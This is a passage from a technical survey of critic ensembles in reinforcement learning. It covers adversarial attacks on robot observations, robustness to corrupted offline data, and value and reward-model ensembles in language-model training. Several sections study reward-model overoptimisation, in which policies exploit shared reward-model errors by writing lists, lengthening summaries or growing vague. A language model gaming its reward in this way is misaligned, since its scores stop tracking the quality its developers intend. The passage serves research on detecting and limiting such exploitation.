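UACER scored 42 points more than RACER on Walker-Run and varied much less between runs. With five runs each, that lead is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The two are indistinguishable on Cheetah-Run. RACER's lead over QARL is less than twice its standard error on every task, and on Cartpole-Balance both score close to the maximum of 500.

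Wu and colleagues did not compare RACER with UACER, or with the simpler baseline of QARL using the mean of its two critics instead of the minimum. If underestimation is the problem that RACER solves, averaging should give much of the benefit without a penalty to tune. UACER's tests on Hopper-Hop suggest that optimism could improve performance further, since the plain mean of five critics did worse there than a decaying optimism bonus.

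## Critic ensembles against altered observations and corrupted data

An outside attacker can falsify the sensor readings that a trained robot receives, or the recorded transitions from which a robot learns. Training more critics does little by itself against either attack. The ensemble methods that do resist them also use the critics' disagreement during training to lower the estimated values of states that an attacker might fake, or to reduce the influence of suspicious records.

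### How a critic guides an attack on observations

Suppose the walker's true state is $s$ and the attacker reports a false state $\hat s$, in which no reading differs from the truth by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The actor responds with the action $\pi(\hat s)$, but the robot still moves from $s$. The most harmful report is therefore the one that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;Q(s,\pi(\hat s)).$$

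Only the actor receives the false state, because the action's real effect depends on the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that an earlier attack also gave the false state to the critic. Correcting this made the attack more successful.

The attacker doesn't know the true Q-values, so a learned critic has to stand in for them. The attacker then changes the readings step by step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. By the chain rule, that direction depends on two things:

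$$\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q(s,\pi(\hat s))=J_\pi(\hat s)^{\top}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi(\hat s)},$$

where the matrix $J_\pi$ records how much each torque changes with each reading. Suppose that adding 0.1 to the reported torso angle raises the knee torque by 0.5, and that each unit of extra torque really lowers the return by 20. The false reading then costs the robot 10. If the critic's slope has the wrong sign, the attacker lowers the reported angle instead and may even help the robot. The attack needs a critic that is right about the slope with respect to the action. An ensemble whose average has a more accurate slope can thus be a better guide for an attacker who gets hold of it.

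An attack can also work without access to the agent's critic. Zhang and colleagues trained a new critic by observing the trained policy, with a penalty that kept its estimates from changing sharply between similar actions. Another of their attacks uses no critic and searches for the false state that most changes the policy's action. They tested both on PPO, an actor-critic algorithm whose own critic estimates the value of states rather than of actions. The attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.05 for the walker and 0.075 for the other robots.

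| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Agent's own critic | Largest change of action | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Attacks guided by the agent's own critic barely reduced the walker's return, while attacks guided by the new critic cut it by 80%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two critics also estimate different quantities. The attacker can only use PPO's critic to find a false state with a low estimated value, and showing the actor such a state doesn't necessarily make it take a harmful action.

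Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same distinction in a motorway driving simulation. Attacks that changed only the agent's observations did more damage when they targeted the actor than when they followed the critic's gradient. Following the critic worked better when the attack moved the surrounding cars, because a low-valued state was then a real danger. They used this second attack to create hard situations for training. It finds such situations only where the critic's gradient points towards real danger, although they did not test how the attack's strength varies with the critic's accuracy.

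### Why extra critics do not protect a fixed actor

A deployed actor runs without its critics. Even if a robot did run them, they would all receive the same false observation. Each critic would estimate the action's value for a posture the robot isn't in, and taking the minimum of their estimates would not correct the error.

The robot's vulnerability depends instead on how much the actor's output changes when its input does. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ without an attack and $\tilde V^\pi(s)$ the expected return under the worst possible attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that

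$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\;\max_{s,\hat s}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any set of actions. As a guarantee this is very weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, while no attack can cost more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound says something only if the distance is below about 1%. Its use is in showing what to penalise, and nothing in it refers to the critics.

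Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to DDPG, which has one critic, on the largest change in the actor's output that a false state within the budget could cause. Under the strongest of five attacks, the penalty raised the return of a four-legged robot from 142 to 1,820 and that of the walker from 790 to 1,986, though the walker's return varied widely between episodes. Training under attack without the penalty did much worse. A PPO walker that faced critic-guided attacks on half of its training steps ended with a return of −11 even without an attack.

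### Smoothing with an ensemble

Smoothing an agent's outputs across neighbouring states is harder with a fixed dataset, because most of the neighbours are not in the data. For example, a posture close to a good one may be the start of a fall, but smoothing gives it a high value too. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses an ensemble to counter this overestimation. It starts from SAC-N with ten critics and adds three terms.

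The first smooths each critic. For a recorded action $a$, let $\delta=Q_i(\hat s,a)-Q_i(s,a)$ be the change in critic $i$'s estimate when a false state replaces the recorded one. RORL searches the neighbourhood for the false state with the largest penalty:

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}=\max_{\hat s}\Big[0.8\,\max(\delta,0)^2+0.2\,\min(\delta,0)^2\Big].$$

An estimate that rises by 4 costs 12.8 and one that falls by 4 costs 3.2, so the term mainly resists false increases.

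The second term is a value penalty. At a perturbed state, RORL takes the action $\hat a$ that the current actor would choose and trains each critic towards

$$Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)-\lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a),$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term makes the actor's action distribution similar at $s$ and $\hat s$.

Yang and colleagues attacked policies trained on data from partly trained agents. The five attacks were random noise, two versions of an attack that maximises the change in the agent's action, and two versions of an attack that minimises the mean value estimate of the agent's own critics. The attack budget, which limits the change to the normalised observations, ranged from 0 to 0.3. Scores are averaged over all budgets and attacks, and scaled so that an expert's return without an attack is 100.

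| Robot | RORL | EDAC, ten critics | SAC-N, ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Walker | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 |

SAC-N's low scores on the walker and hopper are weak evidence about its robustness, because it scored only 47 on the walker and less than 1 on the hopper even without an attack. HalfCheetah allows a fairer comparison, as all three methods scored between 64 and 67 there in separate tests without an attacker. RORL does not use its value penalty on this robot, so it amounts to SAC-N with smoothing, and it led SAC-N by only 2.5 points.

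Yang and colleagues also removed RORL's parts one at a time on the walker task. The strongest attack in this table follows the gradient of the agent's critics.

| Version | Random noise | Strongest attack | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| No critic smoothing | 92.7 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| No actor smoothing | 92.8 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Value penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
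| No value penalty | 68.4 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The value penalty, the part that relies on disagreement between critics, matters most. Removing it lowers scores even under random noise (first column), which barely harms these agents, so some of its benefit is better performance without an attack. But the penalty also seems to add robustness, since the full agent keeps 46% of its random-noise score under the strongest attack, while the agent without the penalty keeps 32% of its own.

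Extra critics also helped when training used their disagreement in this way. RORL performed similarly with six, eight or ten critics under weak attacks on the walker, but considerably better with ten under strong attacks. Smoothing alone was less reliable. Adding it to EDAC gave slightly better results at budgets above 0.2 but clearly worse ones overall. The full method takes 30 seconds per 1,000 updates, compared with 13 for SAC-N, mostly because it searches for the worst false states.

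A further test gives the most direct evidence that an attack's effect depends on the critics guiding it. At the largest attack budget, RORL scored 37 points higher than EDAC on the walker when each agent faced an attack guided by its own critics, and 51 points higher when both faced attacks guided by the same critics. Yang and colleagues conclude that EDAC's critics may have misled the attacker. Tests that use only the agent's own critics can therefore make an agent with misleading critics look robust.

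### Robust values or a robust decision rule

RORL tries to train robustness into the actor. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked whether robustness comes from the learned values or from the rule that turns them into actions. Their agents have a single Q-function and no actor. Each agent can keep a set $M$ of true states consistent with its observations and actions so far, and choose

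$$a=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a).$$

This minimum covers the states the agent might be in, whereas an ensemble's minimum covers several estimates for one reported state.

The method they studied uses this worst-case reasoning both in the training target and when acting. To separate the effects of these two uses, they trained a second Q-function with an ordinary target, then tested each Q-function with the worst-case rule and with a greedy rule that treats the observation as correct. In the main test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid receives a reward of −1 per step, +10 for reaching gold and −10 for hitting a bomb. The attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. For each of 500 runs, they took the worst return across 21 trained attackers and a test with no attacker. The averages over the runs were as follows.

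| Training target | Greedy rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −976 | −744 |
| Ordinary | −950 | −848 |

Standard Q-learning scored −969, so worst-case training gave no protection when the agent then acted greedily. Most of the benefit came from the rule used at test time, but on this small grid that rule greatly lowered scores when there was no attacker. Standard Q-learning averaged 7 without an attacker, while the fully pessimistic agent averaged −687 because about 70% of its episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In 268 of the 500 runs, the pessimistic agent's worst result came in the test without an attacker. On a continuous version of the grid, the drop nearly disappeared (3.7 against 4.1 without an attacker), while the protection remained.

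Venkatesh and colleagues limit their conclusions to agents that act greedily on a value function. Their result is compatible with RORL's, because RORL also trains the actor to respond consistently to false states. Their result still suggests that pessimistic value estimates alone are not enough for a deployed actor, which has no worst-case search.

### How altered transitions distort the targets

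The second attacker changes the dataset before learning begins. For a walking robot that earns a reward of 3 per step, falsely recording one reward as 4 moves the critic's target from 300 to 301. A false next state changes the target far more, because it replaces the whole future value. If the record shows a fallen robot, the target drops from 300 to about 3, and if it shows an impossible posture, the critic may extrapolate to almost any value.

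A few targets then lie very far from the rest, which gives the targets a heavy-tailed distribution. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured this with the kurtosis of the targets $X_i$,

$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\big(\tfrac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2\big)^2},$$

which is 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose that 98 of 100 targets lie 10 from their mean and two lie 300 from it, one on each side. The kurtosis is then about 45, and the two outliers make up 95% of the squared loss, so training mostly tries to fit them. In their experiments, corrupting next states raised the kurtosis sharply, whereas corrupting rewards hardly changed the distribution.

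Corrupted targets can give the actor falsely high values to pursue, but they can also push values down. Yang and colleagues observed this downward effect in IQL, which takes the minimum of two critics, the usual protection against overestimation. When next states in the data were corrupted, IQL repeatedly used the lower of two erratic estimates, and bootstrapping drove the values towards huge negative numbers. A version with one critic did better in this case but notably worse under most other kinds of corruption.

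### Quantiles and the Huber loss

IQL was still the most robust of the existing methods compared. Its actor imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values, and never follows the critics' gradient towards new actions. Ablations suggested that this imitation contributed more to IQL's robustness than its other features did.

Their improved version, RIQL, makes three changes. It normalises all states and next states with a common mean and standard deviation, so that readings with large values don't dominate. It also replaces the squared loss on the error $x$ with the Huber loss:

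$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta)&|x|\le\delta\\[2pt]|x|-\delta/2&|x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

With $\delta=10$, the loss gradient with respect to the critic's output is no larger for an error of 300 than for an error of 10, while under the squared loss it would be 30 times as large.

The third change replaces the minimum of two critics with a low quantile of a larger ensemble. The minimum of two is a special case, and a higher quantile is less pessimistic. RIQL uses this estimate both to learn state values and to weight the actions that the actor imitates, so records on which the critics disagree count for less. SAC-N and EDAC use disagreement mainly to penalise actions missing from the data, whereas RIQL uses it to reduce the influence of doubtful records in the data. The gap between the ensemble's mean and its quantile was larger for corrupted records than for clean ones, probably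 because scattered false records are hard to fit and each critic fits them differently. If an attacker changed many similar records in the same way, the critics could agree on the false value.

Yang and colleagues took data from the replay buffers of partly trained agents and corrupted one element at a time, in 30% of the transitions. Random corruption added noise on the scale of one standard deviation. Adversarial corruption used the slope of a trained value function to find harmful changes, except for rewards, where it reversed the signs. They then tested the finished policies in an uncorrupted simulator. The results below average their published scores over HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, with four runs per robot.

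| Corruption | Imitation only | MSG | EDAC | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 22 | 2 | 1 | 34 | 39 |
| Random, actions | 26 | 38 | 77 | 63 | 73 |
| Random, rewards | 24 | 20 | 15 | 59 | 71 |
| Random, next states | 24 | 7 | 1 | 19 | 58 |
| Adversarial, states | 23 | 7 | 12 | 34 | 52 |
| Adversarial, actions | 12 | 22 | 33 | 31 | 54 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 24 | 27 | 40 | 58 | 65 |
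| Adversarial, next states | 24 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 54 |

Overall, the two pessimistic ensembles, MSG and EDAC, performed about the same as or worse than plain imitation, which ignores rewards. EDAC coped well with noisy actions but failed almost completely when next states were corrupted. On the walker, corrupting 10% of the states, rewards or next states badly hurt both methods. Their critics all learn from the same corrupted data, and training then pushes their actors toward actions those critics overrate.

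RIQL's largest gain over IQL came when next states were corrupted. To see which of RIQL's three changes mattered most, Yang and colleagues corrupted each of the four elements of a transition independently at a rate of 20%, so about 59% of transitions had at least one corrupted element. On the walker and hopper, removing any of the changes lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. The ensemble quantile therefore contributes to RIQL's robustness but is not its main source.

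The Huber loss also has a theoretical guarantee that, with enough data, the critic's estimates approach the correct targets even if the noise is heavy-tailed. The proof assumes that the noise averages zero, but an attacker has no reason to keep the average at zero.

### Weighting records by disagreement

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, use disagreement to decide how much each record should count. If a dataset holds ten records of a forward lean and one overstates the return by 100, their average is only 10 too high. If the false record is the only one, nothing offsets it and the estimate can be 100 too high. Their method therefore gives less weight to records that have few others like them. In the practical version, an ensemble of ten critics supplies the weights. Each record's squared error is multiplied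 by

$$\frac{1}{\max\big(1,\sigma(s,a)\big)},$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. A record on which this is 20 counts a twentieth as much as one on which the critics nearly agree. The method can't tell a false record from a rare but honest one, so it also discounts unusual experience that may be valuable.

Ye and colleagues added these weights to MSG and compared it with ordinary MSG, which uses the same kind of ensemble. They corrupted rewards or next states, randomly or adversarially, on three robots with ten runs each. With the weights, the average return over the twelve tests rose from 1,084 to 2,213. HalfCheetah has the most influence on this average because its scores are largest, and it accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Total returns rose by 195% on HalfCheetah, 81% on the walker and 29% on the hopper. The weighted version beat MSG,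 EDAC and SAC-N in eleven tests. In the twelfth, random reward corruption on HalfCheetah, unweighted SAC-N did slightly better.

These tests measure the value of using the critics' disagreement to weight records, not the value of merely having an ensemble. In both RIQL and weighted MSG, the critics help by reducing the influence of doubtful records. MSG's usual pessimism gave much weaker protection.

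### The loss that no estimator can avoid

Better estimators can reduce the damage from corrupted data, but *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on this reduction that applies to every learning algorithm, with any number of critics.

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 records of 50 state-action pairs, and an attacker may change 1% of the records. The pair with the fewest records has at most 200, so the attacker can change half of them. Rewards are 0 or 1, and half of this pair's recorded rewards are 1. Either the records are unaltered and the action's average reward is 0.5, or the action's reward is always 0 and the attacker changed half of the records. If a second action in the same state has an average reward of 0.25, the better action depends on which case is true. The data are identical in both cases, so whichever action the learner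 prefers, it loses 0.25 per step in one of them. A dataset a hundred times larger would not help, because the attacker could change a hundred times as many records.

In general, let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of corrupted records and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Assume also that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. In the worst case, every algorithm then loses an amount of the order

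$$d\,H\,\epsilon$$

compared with the best policy. In the example, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. The result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides how to collect the data. Once $d$ reaches about $1/\epsilon$, or 100 features with 1% corruption, the guarantee becomes empty. The limit describes the worst problem an attacker could choose, so it doesn't predict the loss on a particular robot, and neural critics don't satisfy the linear assumption.

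In the linear setting, Ye and colleagues' weighting comes close to this limit if the learner knows the total amount of corruption. Zhang and colleagues show that the learner generally needs this knowledge when the data cover only some of the possible states and actions, because no algorithm can then adapt to an unknown $\epsilon$. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues instead tuned the strength of the weighting. That is practical when a clean simulator is available to test the resulting policies, but someone with only the corrupted dataset can't test them this way.

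## Ensembles of value and reward models in language-model training

When the actor is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Such models are usually trained with an actor-critic method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose critic, $V(s)$, estimates the average final reward if the model continues from the partial answer $s$. The reward usually arrives only at the end, either from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score finished answers. PPO makes a token more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, but it never adjusts the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate. When a reward model supplies the reward, training maximises that model's score, so its errors are more exposed to exploitation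 than the critic's.

### What a biased critic can still do

PPO judges each token by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected. Without discounting, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the later estimates cancel and leave $R-V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction. The critic is then only a baseline. For any baseline $b(s)$, the expected contribution to the policy's gradient is

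$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If the critic overrates the partial answer by 0.3, both advantages fall by 0.3 and the difference between them stays the same. A poor baseline therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. *Le Critique* (2026) uses this property to give the critic a reference solution that the policy doesn't have, while keeping the advantage unbiased.

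With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains the critic's estimates for later partial answers, which depend on the chosen token. If the critic overrates a partial answer, its error raises the advantage of a token that leads there. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier, so the critic largely determines which early tokens training reinforces.

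Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a training failure to this dependence. When they trained a model on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker, the model's answers soon became shorter and its scores fell. The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave low scores to incomplete ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose as each answer progressed, which added a positive error to the advantage at every step. The accumulated error was largest for early tokens, and the model learned to stop sooner.

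Yuan and colleagues remedied this by training the critic on answers from a fixed policy before PPO began and using $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets. The score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Averaging several critics copied from the same reward model would not have removed the original bias, because they would all have shared it. At $\lambda=0.95$, errors in the later value estimates bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline term.

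A critic can also be too flat. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, sampled many continuations from points within a model's answers to estimate the true chance of success at each point. That chance often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved. Every position in an answer has the same target $R$, so the critic's loss over the $T$ positions of an answer splits into two parts:

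$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the estimate at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average estimate. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the best-fitting critic would still predict the true values, so the flattening probably reflects limited training. Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three well-separated positions per answer, which cut the critic's error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through an answer and by 21% at 90%. Critics that all learn from the same dense targets would probably all be too flat, and their agreement would hide the problem.

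### Two small critics for a large actor

PPO's critic is normally as large as the actor, which makes training expensive. Many developers have therefore switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead of a critic. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) kept the critic but made it much smaller. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide an actor with 8 billion, though not as well as a full-sized critic.

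Adding a second small critic and averaging the two helped little, because their estimates were nearly identical. Both critics started from the same pretrained model, with only their output layers differing, and then learned from the same answers, whereas critics for simulated robots start from different random weights.

Liu and colleagues restored some diversity by dividing the answers to each prompt between the critics. With two critics and 32 answers per prompt, each critic learns from 16 answers that the other never receives. They warn that dividing the prompts instead could make the critics' estimates diverge unstably. With the answers divided, the critics disagreed much more and their average guided the actor better.

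Splitting the answers between two critics does not by itself reduce sampling noise. If each critic just averaged the rewards in its data, the mean of two critics with 16 answers each would equal the estimate of one critic with all 32. Neural critics don't just average rewards, so combining them can still help, but more disagreement between them isn't evidence of more accuracy. The split also doesn't correct errors that both critics inherit from the pretrained model.

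The method, AsyPPO, also uses the critics' disagreement to change the actor's loss, in two ways:

- It ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, on the reasoning that these positions have little left to teach. With a 4-billion-parameter actor and four updates per sample, this raised the average score by about 6 points.
- It removes the 20% of positions with the most disagreement from the entropy bonus, so that the model isn't encouraged to explore there. The tokens at these positions were typically adverbs and interjections that don't affect the reasoning. This raised the score by about 7 points.

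Neither change is a pessimistic penalty, because disagreement never lowers an estimated value. The critics can also agree either because a position is easy or because they share an error, and AsyPPO ignores the advantage in both cases.

In the largest test, a 14-billion-parameter actor with two 4-billion-parameter critics scored highest on all four mathematics benchmarks, averaging about 3 points more than GRPO. AsyPPO used about 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-sized critic, and each training step was about 20 seconds shorter. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could also guide the 14-billion-parameter actor, but one could not. That comparison overstates the second critic's contribution, because the single critic used the ordinary PPO loss while the pair used both of AsyPPO's changes. All the actors and critics came from the Qwen3 model family, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge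 that more random seeds would strengthen the conclusions.

Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain, but using larger critics did. The mean of two critics also worked better than their minimum, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that overestimation is not a major problem in this setting. Another explanation is that PPO uses the critic as a baseline. In SAC, a low Q-value steers the actor away from an action, but in PPO, lowering the baseline raises the advantage of every possible next token equally. A pessimistic critic can discourage a particular token only through its value estimates for later tokens, so pessimism is less useful in PPO than in SAC.

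### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, asked when PPO's critic is worth having at all. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation turns on how well each update's gradient points in the true direction of improvement. For a batch of $B$ answers, they approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two directions as

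$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual gradients vary. A critic typically lowers $\nu$, but bootstrapping from its errors also lowers $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 16 answers per batch, PPO's cosine is 0.22 and GRPO's is 0.11. Larger batches average out noise but don't correct the critic's bias, so with 4,096 answers PPO reaches only 0.59, while GRPO reaches 0.81.

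The training results followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a model runs commands on a computer for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048. PPO needed 91 GPU-hours to match a GRPO run that took 342, but at the largest batch size GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The computer tasks had only one training run per setting.

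The critics in this study also received extra information, such as reference answers, so an ordinary critic might help less. Wei and colleagues did not test ensembles. By their account, an ensemble should help most where PPO bootstraps heavily, because more accurate later estimates would raise $c$, and should make little difference where the critic is only a baseline and batches are large.

### Reward-model ensembles under strong optimisation

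Policy optimisation searches directly for errors in a learned reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, PPO makes long answers more likely. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler search that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles against both kinds of search in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, with different random seeds, and in some tests reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The policy maximised the mean of the five models' scores, the minimum, or the mean minus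 a multiple of the variance.

Under best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but with noisy labels it eventually declined under the mean. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in quality but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

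With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The larger increase shows that, without the penalty, the policy moved towards answers that some of the models overrated. Disagreement between models can reveal this kind of error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, also with different seeds, to compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. Combining preference-trained reward models also required a correction that critics don't need. Preferences determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model's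 scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small loss that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once a policy had been optimised against one of them. Models with the same pretraining still overrated many of the same answers. In a summarisation task with best-of-$n$ sampling, a larger evaluator rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with separately pretrained members. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum worked worse than the alternatives.

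Some errors remained even with the separately pretrained ensembles. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's answers had moved far from the training data, and that every reward model extrapolated to them in the same wrong direction.

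AsyPPO divides answers between critics to give them different training data after pretraining, but in these results the reward models gained most from separate pretraining. Pretraining several large critics from scratch would take far more resources than AsyPPO saves in memory.

A theoretical result explains why the KL penalty matters so much when errors are shared. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, set out, the policy that best balances the score $r$ against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

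$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. If every reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the policy multiplies its probability, relative to an equally good answer, by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and 148 at $\beta=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a growing ensemble approaches the performance of the true reward if its members' errors average out, but that exploitation persists if the members share errors.

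### Audits of current evaluator ensembles

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory of shared error on five reward models from three families. In their first audit, two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and a separate reward model served as the measure of quality. Using four evaluators instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but it narrowed the quality gap between the chosen answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%. They tested each ensemble size with only one set of evaluators, so some of the difference may come from which models were in the set.

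Their second audit avoided that problem by testing all 31 combinations of the five evaluators on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. With all five, the plain mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a rule that weights evaluators by their error covariance each reached 10.8%, and the best single evaluator reached 7.5%. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer available, and every rule failed to pick one for most of those problems.

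Averaged over all combinations, five evaluators picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also overestimated quality clearly less. But the language model that wrote the answers was very weak, with only about 3% of its answers correct, so the audit provides little evidence about more capable models.

Afrin and Shihab had less success measuring shared error in practice. Their method needs two outside measures of quality with independent errors. The two reward models they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they did not rank open-ended answers similarly. On the one task with a usable checker, the method's guarantee was valid but too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of answers instead of the 80 they had.

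### How far the evidence applies to Q-value critics

Reward models are a better test of the defence than PPO's critics, because the policy is trained directly to get high reward-model scores, as SAC's actor is trained to get high Q-values. Some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble, which is good evidence that using different random seeds doesn't ensure that members differ in the errors optimisation will exploit. The benefit of combining an ensemble with a KL penalty also agrees with the results on fixed datasets, where keeping the actor close to recorded actions limits how far it can exploit a critic.

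The numbers from critic ensembles don't carry over to reward models. A reward model scores a finished answer and doesn't bootstrap, so its errors don't accumulate from step to step. Using the plain mean of the ensemble may therefore be safer for reward models than for a critic's target, where bootstrapping can multiply a small upward bias. Too much pessimism is also less dangerous for a reward model, because underestimates don't accumulate either. Best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO use only the reward model's scores, whereas SAC's actor follows the critic's gradient and can exploit errors that random sampling would rarely find. Pretraining gives reward models a common source of error that randomly initialised critics don't have, although those critics can acquire shared errors by training on a common target.

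The reward models in these experiments also stayed fixed while the policy changed. A Q-value critic that learns online receives new data about the actions its actor overrates and can correct errors that a fixed reward model would keep. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers retrained the reward models on new feedback during optimisation, which would more closely resemble online actor-critic learning.
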